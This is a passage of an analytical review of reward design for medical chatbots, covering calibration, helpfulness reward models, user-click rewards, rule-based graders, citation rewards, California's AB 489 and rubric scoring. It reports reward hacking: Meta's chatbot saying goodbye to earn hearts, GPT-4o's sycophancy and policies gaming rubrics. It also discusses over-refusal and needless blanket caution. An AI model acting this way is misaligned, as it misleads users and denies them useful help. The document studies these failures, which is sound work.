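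#### Calibration in medical systems

Researchers have begun to build such rewards into medical models. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a diagnostic system that receives a large reward for a correct answer given with high confidence and a large penalty for a wrong answer given with high confidence. The penalty for a wrong answer is smallest when the model has little confidence in it.

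*CARE* (2026) applies a similar idea to questions about medical images, adding a calibration reward to rewards for format and correctness. It measures confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer, rather than from a number the model writes down. Patients don't see these probabilities, so a chatbot's developer would still have to turn them into words such as "probably" or "ask a pharmacist first".

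All these rewards depend on whether the answer was right. Exam questions and coded diagnoses have answers that can be checked exactly, but for free-form advice the training algorithm would have to rely on something like Alibaba's claim judge. If 60% of a set of claims were true, the judge, at its published error rates, would accept 92% of the true claims and 65% of the false ones, or about 81% of the whole set. A policy whose confidence perfectly matched the judge's verdicts would therefore report 81% confidence in claims that are true only 60% of the time.

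## How is helpfulness scored, by annotators and by users?

A helpfulness score needs fewer physicians than an honesty score, but it also reflects people's preference for long, polished and friendly answers. Alibaba uses judgments from annotators, who compare answers, and from users, who click "like" or "dislike".

### QuarkMed's helpfulness reward

Li and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of real prompts from online logs and had several language models answer them. Annotators marked which answers they preferred. Answers from a single model tend to share a style, and a reward model trained on only one style may score others inaccurately. The team says the variety helped its reward model generalise.

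Even a varied collection can't cover everything the policy will write later. Suppose the annotators saw answers of 200 to 500 words and mildly preferred the longer ones because they covered more. Reinforcement learning may then push the policy towards 1,000-word answers, which score even higher although no annotator has judged one. To counter this, Li and colleagues sent new samples from the policy to annotators during training and used the labels to update the reward model. If annotators prefer a concise answer to a padded one, the updated model learns to score padding lower.

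The team doesn't report how many rounds of relabelling it needed or how long the answers were before and after relabelling. In its comparison of finished models, the GRPO version scored 2.56 out of 3 for comprehensiveness, behind DeepSeek-R1 (2.60) and the version trained with Direct Preference Optimization (2.72). Comprehensiveness was the only one of the six dimensions scored out of 3 on which it came last. The relabelling may have shortened answers too much, but without figures for length this is a guess.

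### Six parts of a helpful answer

In the 2026 paper, Xu and colleagues divide helpfulness into six parts and give annotators a list of 28 faults to look for.

| Part | What a good answer does | Examples of listed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Answers the question and follows its instructions | Misreading what the user wants; accepting a false premise |
| Logical coherence | Reasons without gaps or contradictions | Main claims that conflict; abrupt jumps between sentences |
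| Completeness | Covers every essential point | Leaving out a core point |
| Harmlessness | Avoids content of medium or high risk | A missing medication warning; hidden advertising; superstition |
| Practicality | Stays focused and gives clear conclusions to act on | None |
| Presentation | Opens and closes with a summary, and reads smoothly | Repetition; excessive jargon; poor grammar |

Annotators also record how much of the answer a fault affects. An answer that recommends ibuprofen at the start and forbids it at the end has a document-level fault. A paragraph that drifts off the subject has a paragraph-level fault, and a badly chosen word is a sentence-level fault. Another list has 13 merits, such as steps that the reader can carry out or an analogy that makes a difficult idea clear. Xu and colleagues say these labels give the reward model denser feedback, but they don't explain how the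 labels enter its training, and a standard Bradley–Terry model is trained only on which answer annotators preferred.

For each pair of answers, annotators also grade the difference as significant, moderate or slight. It is significant if, for example, one answer is correct and the other has severe factual errors, moderate if the weaker answer is still partly usable, and slight if the answers differ only in details such as style. Annotators are instructed to prefer the more concise of two otherwise equal answers.

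These grades don't closely reflect how medically dangerous an answer is. A large gap in formatting or readability can count as a significant difference, while the gap between rigorous medical guidance and an answer that is "not incorrect but potentially misleading" counts as only moderate. A reward model that gives more weight to significant differences could therefore learn more from bad formatting than from misleading advice.

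### How a missing warning can disappear

One harmlessness fault, "medical risk", applies when an answer omits a necessary medication warning or advice to see a doctor, or fails to warn about unapproved drugs or off-label use (use for a purpose the regulator has not approved). Because harmlessness is part of helpfulness, good marks on the other parts can make up for a missing warning.

For example, two answers about ibuprofen for a sore knee might be scored from 0 to 1 on each of the six parts, all weighted equally. The first gets 1 on five parts but 0 for harmlessness because it doesn't mention the danger of taking ibuprofen with warfarin, so it averages 0.83. The second includes the warning and gets 1 for harmlessness but 0.75 on the other five parts, so it averages 0.79. The answer without the warning scores higher, and giving helpfulness more weight in the total reward would only widen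 the gap.

Xu and colleagues do not publish a formula like this. Their annotators weigh the parts themselves when they choose between answers, and may well treat a missing warning as decisive. But the reward model produces a single number, so the score doesn't show whether they did. The list of merits also places empathy and humane care under harmlessness, where a kind tone could offset a missing warning.

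The honesty reward offers little protection against omitted warnings because it checks only the claims an answer makes. A written checklist can catch the omission if its author thought to include that warning.

The reward model is also least reliable on questions about precautions, where warnings matter most. Xu and colleagues report scores of 0.57 on precautions and 0.62 on treatment plans, compared with 0.71 on the effectiveness of treatments and 0.74 on the causes of disease. If these scores are the share of pairs the model ranks correctly, 0.57 is only slightly better than chance.

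The model's accuracy is close to 90% for scores above 0.8 or below 0.2 but drops noticeably for scores between 0.4 and 0.6. Mediocre answers are harder to separate from barely acceptable ones than good answers are from terrible ones. This could matter for GRPO, because the answers it compares are often similar in quality. The team now focuses its labelling on the middle range.

### Balancing length and adding ties

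Xu and colleagues try to stop the reward model from using length as a shortcut. They sort the training pairs into buckets and sample from them so that length is a poor guide to the winner. If the longer answer wins in 70 of 100 pairs, for example, a model that only counted words would be right 70% of the time. The team could instead train on 30 pairs where the longer answer wins and 30 where the shorter one wins, leaving 40 unused. Counting words would then work only half the time, and the model would have to learn something about the content.

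In a test on medical precautions, balancing a set of 1,456 pairs raised average accuracy from 70.62% to 71.91%. A larger set of 2,030 pairs without balancing reached 70.96%. Xu and colleagues do not say how they balanced this set, but length is the only kind of balancing they describe. The gain is small, and they report no margin of error.

The team's other correction was to add tied pairs. As the previous section described, adding 500 ties made the reward model better at judging multi-turn conversations, but adding 1,000 made it worse. In the same experiments, the model became worse at judging answers to single questions. Its accuracy on a group of test sets without multi-turn conversations fell at every step as the team added more multi-turn pairs, from 70.47% with none to 68.04% with 3,500. Adding the 500 ties lowered it further to 66.81%, the lowest result of any run.

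### Training a chatbot to earn "Love"

Annotators are paid to follow instructions, and their preferences may differ from those of the people who use the chatbot. Users' reactions are plentiful and cost little to collect, so several companies have tried training on them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the most informative public experiment, in which Meta trained a general chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that Meta AI users can attach to responses.

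Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart. The team assembled a million responses, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict the probability of a heart. The team chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts were more closely linked to whether users came back. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

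Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In all three, the helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward had a weight of 0.3. Only the weight of the Love reward differed. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Measure | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | (baseline) | +9.7% | +28% |
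| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means about 280 more per million prompts. The helpfulness score comes from a separate reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. Han and colleagues report that it fell by 4% for the middle version and 16% for the last, but percentages mean little on a scale with no natural zero. If these are raw Bradley–Terry scores, the 0.25 gap between the baseline and the last version implies that an annotator would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time.

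Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model learned this association, and training then made the chatbot say goodbye more often, even when the conversation wasn't over. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times and the version with the highest Love weight said goodbye each time.

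Both versions trained on Love also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In a medical chatbot, asking fewer questions would be worse than the goodbyes, because safe advice often depends on the user's age, other medicines or how long the symptoms have lasted. But the effect may not carry over directly to medical chats, since the largest gains in hearts came from role-play, relationship support and casual company.

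Answer length changed by no more than 2%, so monitoring it would not have revealed the problem. Han and colleagues found that the Love reward was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so it could not replace a reward for accuracy. It also sometimes penalised justified refusals. Filtering the training data barely reduced that bias, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counter it.

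Across ten earlier chatbots, the Love reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions (hearts) among real users. This shows only that the model can predict hearts very well, though Xu and colleagues cite it as evidence that likes are strongly linked to long-term retention. The evidence on retention is the much weaker relationship between first-day hearts and activity in the second week.

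OpenAI had similar trouble in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In a passage highlighted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the company says this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blames too much focus on short-term feedback. Because several things changed at once, the episode is weaker evidence than Meta's controlled comparison.

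*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes conversational models in commercial use, gives one reason such rewards discourage questions. Users often leave no reaction when a chatbot asks for clarification, then give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows. A model that predicts thumbs-up therefore scores a long, immediate answer above a useful question. The developers no longer use these predictions as a direct reward, only as an extra score when choosing the best of several sampled answers for the policy to learn from.

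### Cleaning likes and dislikes

Xu and colleagues also avoid training directly on clicks. In a random sample, they judged 96% of likes to be reasonable but only 76% of dislikes. They attribute the noise in user feedback to passing moods, style preferences, expectations and chance. A user might dislike a correct answer because it contains bad news.

A user's like or dislike, even a reasonable one, doesn't show whether an answer is medically correct. In Alibaba's tests, adding the reward based on likes and dislikes lowered the honesty score.

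Dislikes may also miss the most dangerous answers. Participants in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) readily used the thumbs buttons to report an unhelpful response, but when a response seemed potentially harmful, some initially looked for another way to report it.

A single click also doesn't show what the user was reacting to. For *DIYHealth Suite* (2026), 36 people rated a home-health model's answers on six separate points, including whether an answer was useful, a suitable length and safe to follow. Separate ratings show which qualities an answer lacks, but few users would fill in six after every reply, and the safety rating still measures only how safe an answer seems to them.

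Alibaba instead uses a language model to infer the reasons. The model reads the conversation and the answer, looks for strengths and weaknesses, and predicts whether the user clicked like or dislike. It judges the answer's correctness, coherence, relevance, completeness, utility and presentation, but not its harmlessness, which was part of the annotators' scheme.

The team compared three versions of this model:

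| What the model writes | Overall accuracy | Likes identified | Dislikes identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 48.5% | 6.7% | 94.7% |
| Label, then explanation | 58.0% | 61.0% | 54.7% |
| Explanation, then label | 61.0% | 87.6% | 31.6% |

A language model writes one token at a time, so it can use its explanation to choose the label only if it writes the explanation first. Otherwise, the explanation can only justify a label already chosen.

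The improvement from 48.5% to 61.0%, which Xu and colleagues present as large, starts from a very low point. The figures in the table imply that about 52.5% of the test examples were likes, so a program that always answered "like" would beat the label-only model and come within nine points of the best one.

The best version also misses more than two-thirds of the dislikes, which are the clicks most likely to point to a fault. The version that gives its label first is less accurate overall, but its accuracy is much more even across the two kinds of click.

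The paper doesn't specify exactly what happens when the model's result differs from a user's click. Discarding those clicks would remove 68% of all dislikes. Only about 24% of dislikes were unreasonable, so even if all of those were discarded, more than half of the reasonable dislikes would be discarded too.

### Turning clicks into pairs

A Bradley–Terry model learns from pairs of answers to the same question, but a user's click applies to only one answer. Pairs may not be essential, because in a test with annotators' labels, Han and colleagues found that training on separate answers gave only 3% lower accuracy than training on pairs, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 samples. Users' clicks are noisier than those labels, however, and Xu and colleagues chose to construct the missing answer in each pair.

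Alibaba adapted a method from *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024). The developer decides whether a second answer should be better or worse than the first, then has a language model write it to differ in specific respects, such as accuracy or coverage. Alibaba takes those respects from the explaining model's analysis. For example, if a user liked an answer and, according to the analysis, its clear warning about bleeding was a strength, the rewriting model weakens the warning and the original is labelled the better answer. If a user disliked an answer for vague advice on dosage, the rewriting model makes the advice specific and the original is labelled the worse answer.

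The team also generates alternative answers with different versions of its chatbot and different amounts of randomness. A language model judge then checks all the pairs. Of the pairs based on real clicks, 92% were in the right order, compared with 83% of the purely synthetic ones.

Knowing why a user reacted a certain way does not clearly make a chatbot better. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied the feedback users give in their later messages, such as requests for clarification. Training on the content of this feedback, as well as on whether it was positive or negative, improved a model's answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

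Length is also a problem in Alibaba's pairs. In all 64 of the like-based pairs that the team examined, the winning answer was longer, averaging 650 compared with 400 (the paper does not give the unit), so a reward model could match the labels on these pairs just by measuring length. The winning answers are probably longer because the easiest way to make a good answer worse is to remove something from it.

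Xu and colleagues say they balance lengths when they sample these pairs, but selection alone can't balance a set in which the shorter answer never wins. The pairs from dislikes can supply some examples, since the shorter answer won in 21 of them and the longer one in 12. The team could also pad some of the liked answers to create longer, worse versions.

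## How are content rules checked, and where do the rules come from?

Developers know what they want from a content rule and can write it down, whereas a reward model has to infer why annotators and users prefer one answer to another. Some rules concern presentation, such as requiring the chatbot to name a dated source. Others limit its role, such as forbidding it to diagnose or prescribe. A few come from the law; California now prohibits chatbots from posing as doctors.

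A few lines of code can check whether a citation includes a year. Deciding whether an answer amounts to a diagnosis takes some understanding of language, so developers use another language model to check rules like that.

### QuarkMed's General Verifier

Li and colleagues trained a model of this kind, the General Verifier, for formats with strict requirements, such as health notes. It takes an answer and a written list of principles, and scores how well the answer follows them. For a health note, the principles might be to open with a one-sentence conclusion and to avoid brand names.

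If the editors later decide that every note should end with advice on when to see a doctor, they add a line to the list. With a Bradley–Terry reward model, they would need new preference pairs that show the difference between notes with and without this advice, and would then have to retrain the model. The policy needs further training in either case, because a new rule changes only how its notes are scored.

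Developers can also use the list to respond quickly to reward hacking. If the policy starts opening every note with the same reassuring sentence, they can add a rule against it. Li and colleagues say this works well for stylistic faults that ordinary reward models struggle to cover. But someone has to notice the habit first, and the policy can still develop a different one after the rule is added.

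The verifier also has to apply the rules correctly, and Li and colleagues don't report how often it does. In their comparison of finished models, the GRPO version scored 2.94 out of 3 for formatting. DeepSeek-R1, which had no training against the verifier, scored 2.92, so the test left almost no room for improvement. The team also warns that a policy fitted tightly to one scheme may become brittle when the scheme changes, such as when a new version of the disease codes comes out.

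### Rules as yes-or-no questions

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, describes a similar method in much more detail. The researchers trained a general chatbot to follow written rules on requests about self-harm, crime, hate speech and erotic content. They had found that language models are more accurate at answering one specific question, such as whether a text contains an apology, than at rating an answer against a long policy. So they broke the policy into short statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "Response contains a short apology" or "Response contains judgmental language".

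A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ is the score from an ordinary helpfulness reward model, $\phi_i$ is mostly the grader's probability for statement $i$, and $w_i$ is that statement's weight. (Some of the $\phi_i$ are combined probabilities, such as the chance that the whole answer counts as ideal.)

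Suppose a user asks a medical chatbot for an antibiotic for a sore throat. The helpfulness model gives 2 points to an answer that prescribes one and 1 point to an answer that explains why a doctor should look at the throat first. The grader assigns "prescribes a drug to this user" a probability of 0.9 for the first answer and 0.1 for the second. If that probability is multiplied by a weight of −1 and added to the helpfulness score, the totals are 1.1 and 0.9, so the prescription still scores higher. With a weight of −3, the totals are −0.7 and 0.7, so the second answer scores higher.

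Mu and colleagues let an algorithm find the weights. For each of about 6,700 prompts, they had a language model write one ideal answer, two with flaws such as a judgmental tone, and one unacceptable answer. The algorithm then adjusted the weights so that, as far as possible, the better answer in each pair scored at least one point higher. In the antibiotic example, that takes a weight of −2.5 or lower. Each type of response has only about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The only human labels were for 518 answers, and the researchers used them to tune the grader's instructions.

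They compared the result with a model trained only for helpfulness and with one that also learned from annotators' safety ratings. Researchers on the team, who could not see which model had written which answer, judged the outputs:

| Training | Answers free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With annotators' safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
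| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules removed more than half of the disallowed content and raised unnecessary refusals by about one point. Mu and colleagues give the rules a combined score of 97.1 and the annotators' ratings 91.7, but that score counts both kinds of mistake equally. On 790 unsafe prompts from a public collection, the version trained on annotators' ratings avoided disallowed content 99.8% of the time, compared with 96.0% for the version trained with the rules. A medical developer might accept many unnecessary refusals to close that gap on a rule about overdoses, but very few on a rule about tone.

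The annotators' version also shows that preference pairs can fail to capture a rule. After the first training run, the model refused every safe request in the test set. The annotators had received detailed instructions, but their data contained too few low-rated refusals, so the reward model did not learn to penalize refusals of harmless questions. In another experiment, some annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. A one-sentence written rule can address either problem.

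#### How good the grader has to be

The method depends heavily on the grader. The largest grader, similar in size to GPT-4, judged 93.6% of the statements correctly. One trained with about 0.5% as much computing power judged 74.8% correctly, and the smallest 43.8%. If errors were independent, the largest grader would judge ten statements about one answer all correctly 52% of the time, and the 74.8% grader about 5% of the time. Combining the judgments in a weighted sum can reduce the effect of some of these mistakes. Chatbots trained with smaller graders were about as safe but refused more harmless requests.

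Mu and colleagues chose subjects where a policy can specify the right response in advance. Medical rules are often less clear-cut, and the experiment doesn't show how well a grader would judge whether responses follow them.

Later researchers have mostly moved from one list of rules for a whole category to separate criteria for each question. Xu and colleagues describe two examples from 2025 in their review. *OpenRubrics* generates such criteria in bulk and separates hard rules from broader principles. *Online Rubrics Elicitation* adds criteria during training to catch unforeseen faults. OpenAI has since turned to safe-completion training, which scores the model more on the safety of its answer than on whether it refused.

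### Points for a good citation

Alibaba uses ordinary code to check some presentation rules for its newer medical model. Xu and colleagues argue that matching text strings gives a clearer signal than a neural reward model for something as rigid as a citation.

Before applying the reward, they taught the policy to cite through fine-tuning. They labelled each retrieved document with its source, its date and a grade for authority, with A for clinical guidelines and textbooks. With 200 training examples, the model named an authoritative source in 17% of test answers. With 1,000 examples it did so in 76%, and adding more didn't help. It still invented sources, garbled the format and added citations to questions that didn't need them, so the team went on to reinforcement learning with this reward:

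$$R_{\text{rule}}(y) = \mathbb{I}_{\text{fmt}}(y) + \mathbb{I}_{\text{gold}}(y) - \sum_{k} \mathbb{I}_{\text{err}_k}(y)$$

Each $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if its condition holds for answer $y$ and 0 otherwise. The first rewards the standard format, a title followed by a year. The second rewards a source from the gold set, the documents that count as correct for that question. The errors include a wrong source name, a source outside the gold set and repetition.

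Suppose the gold set for the warfarin question contains the textbook *Internal Medicine* (2024). Read literally, the formula gives these scores:

| Citations in the answer | Format | Gold source | Errors | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Internal Medicine* (2024), once | +1 | +1 | 0 | 2 |
| *Internal Medicine* (2024), needlessly repeated | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| A real guideline outside the gold set | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
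| *Internal Medicine* (2024) and a misnamed source outside the set | +1 | +1 | −2 | 0 |

The training settings also list a separate hallucination penalty, which would lower the last score to −1 if the source didn't exist.

An answer can earn at most 2 points, however many good sources it cites, and each further citation risks a penalty. The safest strategy is therefore to cite only one reliable source. That may suit a short answer, but the chatbot earns no more points for supporting a second claim that needs its own source.

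The formula doesn't check whether the source supports the sentence. An answer that said ibuprofen is safe with warfarin and cited *Internal Medicine* (2024) would earn the full 2 points, even if the textbook warned against the combination. The claim checker described earlier might catch the error, but it misses about two-thirds of false claims. Citing a respectable source may also make a false statement more dangerous, because readers have more reason to believe it.

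#### Coverage that rises and falls

Xu and colleagues tried the basic reward at weights of 1 and 3, and an enhanced version with an extra reward for "Accurate Attribution Source". They measured coverage, which appears to be the share of answers with a citation, and accuracy, which appears to be the share of those citations that were right. They highlight that the enhanced version's coverage rose from 31.2% at step 100 to 60.2% at step 700, with 96.4% accuracy.

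The full record is much less steady:

| Training step | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31.2% | 82.1% |
| 400 | 50.5% | 83.0% |
| 500 | 40.9% | 91.9% |
| 600 | 45.2% | 97.6% |
| 650 | 55.9% | 96.2% |
| 700 | 60.2% | 96.4% |
| 750 | 32.3% | 90.0% |
| 800 | 46.2% | 95.3% |

Coverage was highest in the run at step 700. By step 750 it had lost nearly all its gain since step 100, and by step 800 about half of that gain had returned. A developer could keep the model from step 700, but its coverage will probably be lower on new questions, because it would be chosen for having the highest score in a run that fluctuates this much.

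Every coverage figure is consistent with a test of 93 questions, which would mean 56 answers with citations at step 700, 30 at step 750 and 43 at step 800. If so, two, three and two of these were wrong, and the drop in accuracy to 90% would then reflect one extra mistake among far fewer citations. The fall in coverage is too large for the small test size to explain, so the policy's tendency to cite did change.

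Averaging over the eight checkpoints that all three runs share, from step 400 to step 750, smooths out some of this movement:

| Reward | Average coverage | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, weight 1 | 48.9% | 86.0% |
| Basic, weight 3 | 48.8% | 84.4% |
| Enhanced, weight 1 | 47.8% | 92.7% |

Tripling the weight on the citation reward brought no improvement. The extra reward for correct attribution raised accuracy by nearly seven points and left coverage about the same. These are single runs on a small test, but they suggest that specifying what makes a good citation helped more than increasing the reward for one.

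It's unclear whether reinforcement learning made the model cite more often than fine-tuning had, because the two stages were evidently measured on different tests. The fine-tuned model named an authority in 76% of answers on a test of about 1,080 questions, which is higher than the best coverage in any later run.

### When to add a table or an image

Code can easily detect a table, but it can't determine whether one would help the reader. A table would probably help in a comparison of five painkillers, but not in the answer to a yes-or-no question about ibuprofen. Xu and colleagues therefore trained an eight-billion-parameter model to assess from the title and content whether a table or an image was suitable. It was right in 83 of 97 test cases for tables and 97 of 100 for images.

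In live use, however, the chatbot rarely produced tables or images. The team added a reward for including them where they were suitable and a penalty for overusing them. Coverage rose from 1% to 3% for tables and from 3% to 12% for images. Xu and colleagues don't publish the formula or the size of the penalty, so nobody outside the company can work out when an extra table starts to lower the reward.

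Without the penalty, the reward would teach the policy to put a table in every answer. The penalty works only if the model can judge when a table is suitable, and the test may overstate how well it does this because more than half of the test cases suited a table. The model approved 48 of those 56 cases, but it also approved 6 of the 41 unsuitable ones, or about 15%. If only one live answer in 20 suited a table, these rates would give roughly 14 wrong approvals and 4 correct ones in every 100 answers, and the reward would mostly encourage unnecessary tables. Xu and colleagues say that precision stayed high during reinforcement learning, but they don't give the figure.

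A policy also learns to follow a format faster than it learns medical reasoning, so format rewards can crowd out accuracy when developers add all the scores together.

### Limits on the chatbot's role

A rule against diagnosing is much harder to check than a rule about citations. A search for the word "diagnose" would flag "I can't diagnose you" and miss "You have gastritis". A language model can tell these apart, but it needs a rule that covers the cases in between. "This sounds like gastritis, though a doctor would need to examine you" names a disease without confirming it. "Adults usually take 400 mg" is general information, but it comes close to a prescription when the user has just described a headache.

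In Alibaba's expert checklists, an answer can lose points for breaking the ban on diagnosis. One published checklist, for a question on cancer screening, includes an item that grades caution at three levels. An answer fails if it presents its advice as a final treatment plan without recommending a doctor, partly passes if it briefly mentions medical care, and fully passes if it clearly recommends that a physician draw up a personal plan. A chatbot could pass by attaching the same advice to every answer, even when the question is trivial, which would be the medical counterpart of the needless refusals in OpenAI's experiment.

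Other parts of the training work against the role limit. In its first round of reinforcement learning, QuarkMed earned reward for naming the right disease or drug. The model that explains users' dislikes counts weak diagnostic guidance and missing advice on medication as faults. None of this contradicts the role limit outright, since a chatbot can identify the likely disease and still present it as a possibility. But the verifier then has to distinguish a possibility from a firm diagnosis by a few words of phrasing.

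### What the law adds

Neither Quark paper names a law behind these limits, but a recent California law applies directly to a chatbot's wording. The state already barred people from falsely using professional medical titles. Those bans explicitly applied only to individuals and corporations that misrepresented themselves, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), an analysis of an early draft. The new law extends the bans to companies that develop or deploy an AI system. It covers restricted terms in both a system's advertising and its "functionality", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025).

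The final text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) also prohibits wording that implies an AI's advice comes from a licensed human. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. State licensing boards enforce it, and the California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* says that investigators may examine websites, advertising and chatbots. The board also tells its licensees to label AI-generated material and check it before use.

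Automatic checks can cover only part of this:

| Requirement | What a check could test | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| No protected titles for the AI | Whether the chatbot calls itself a doctor or psychologist | Titles missing from the developer's list |
| No suggestion that a licensed person is answering | Phrases such as "my patients" or "in my clinic" | What users infer from the app's name or a picture beside the answer |
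| No misleading advertising | The wording of web pages and app listings, in a separate review | Everything, if the check reads only the chatbot's answers |
| Professionals must check AI material they use | Whether the text carries an AI label | Whether anyone actually read it |

Even for the first check, the checker has to identify whom "doctor" refers to, because a plain search for the word would flag "ask your doctor", which is part of many good answers.

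The law is also much narrower than Alibaba's ban on diagnosis. An accurate answer signed "Dr Lee" could break its rule on titles. The same rule doesn't prohibit an answer that gives a dangerous dose, as long as the answer openly comes from an AI. A legal check therefore can't replace an honesty or harmlessness score.

A developer may even have to reverse an existing goal to comply. Senior physicians who compared versions of Alibaba's model on difficult questions also scored its persona, and Xu and colleagues list "maintenance of the physician persona" among the strengths of their preferred version. A company serving California would have to ensure that such a persona never suggested a licensed doctor was replying. With a General Verifier, the company could add that principle for Californian users, but it would still have to train the policy model on it.

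Training alone is unlikely to be enough, because a reward makes prohibited terms rarer but seldom eliminates them, and each use counts as a separate violation. If the chatbot still called itself a doctor in one answer out of 1,000, a million answers would contain 1,000 potential violations. For a rule like this, a developer would also want to check each answer before the user sees it.

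## How do written checklists score several dimensions at once?

Many developers score medical answers with a rubric, a separate checklist for each question. Its items can cover accuracy, completeness, safety and tone, so one rubric can score several dimensions at once. A language model acting as judge marks the items, and the total becomes the reward. Each question gets its own checklist because most of what makes a medical answer good depends on the question. Advice about warfarin should mention bleeding, while advice about a fever depends on whether the patient is a baby or an adult. Some rules, such as a ban on diagnosis or a rule about citations, can apply to every answer.

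### One question, five items

Suppose a user writes, "I take warfarin. Can I have ibuprofen for a sore knee?" The table shows an invented rubric for this question and a judge's marks for two answers. The short answer warns of bleeding and suggests asking a pharmacist about paracetamol. The long answer does the same and adds the signs of bleeding and a tip about ice, but it also says taking ibuprofen with food makes the combination safe.

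| Item | Type | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests asking about paracetamol instead | Important | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent help | Important | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Suggests ice or rest | Extension | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids saying that food makes the combination safe | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes | No |

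The weights are those of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from the data company Scale AI that calls extension items "optional". The reward is the share of the available points that an answer earns:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of item $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer satisfies it and 0 if not. The short answer earns 2.6 of 3.6 points, or 0.72. The long answer earns 2.7 points, or 0.75, so training would favour the answer that could injure someone. The two additional items are together worth 1.0, which is more than the 0.9 the mistake costs. Any pitfall weight above 1.0 would reverse the order here, but a rubric with more extras would need a higher one.

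A reply that only said "please see a doctor" would still earn 0.25 for avoiding the pitfall. This does no harm in GRPO, which compares answers to the same question, but it inflates published scores. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied this kind of credit to HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which a language model grades answers against physicians' checklists. Scores rose throughout because the tested model already avoided most of the listed mistakes.

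### Adding up the items or judging the whole

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each item separately and the formula above adds up the points. In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole rubric, including the importance labels, and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

For the main medical experiment, the team collected about 20,000 questions and had GPT-4o write a rubric for each from a reference answer. The rubrics averaged 7.5 items. The policy, a seven-billion-parameter model, wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o mini judged them.

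Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. On HealthBench, it scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's 1-to-10 rating without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues say fixed weights give developers more control but can be brittle. An implicit judge could detect that the long answer's advice about food undermines its warning, but a developer would no longer know which item had lowered the score, or by how much.

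The gain was much smaller over a judge without a rubric that could compare each answer with the reference. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the medical content of the reference answer, which the rubric breaks into items. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being correct and concise, did worse than a separate rubric for each question because it missed what each question required.

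Rubrics helped most when the judge was weak. With a seven-billion-parameter judge, the trained policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, it scored 25.0% with rubrics and 24.9% without. In the main experiment, GPT-4o mini also graded the final tests, so some of the improvement may come from the policy learning what that judge scores highly.

### Items that describe mistakes

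Gunjal and colleagues found that removing pitfall items did not change the policy's score on 1,000 HealthBench questions, which was 37.2% either way. Pitfall items should be the main protection against dangerous advice, but the team suggests that a language model writing a rubric has difficulty predicting which mistakes another model will make.

The wording of the pitfall items may also be part of the problem. In the explicit method, an answer gains 0.9 points for satisfying a pitfall item, which works only if the item describes good behaviour, such as "avoids misinformation". According to a footnote, the items are worded this way. But under the published instructions, the rubric writer must begin each pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and give it a negative weight. If an item reading "Does not mention the risk of bleeding" went into the explicit formula unchanged, the policy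 would earn points for leaving out the warning.

Judges can misread negative items too. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), which describes an earlier model from the *Baichuan-M3* developers, reports that when an item described bad behaviour, judges often assessed whether the answer was good instead of whether the behaviour was present. They could then mark a good answer as meeting the item and deduct points for a mistake it hadn't made. The Baichuan team fixed this by writing separate judging instructions for positive and negative items.

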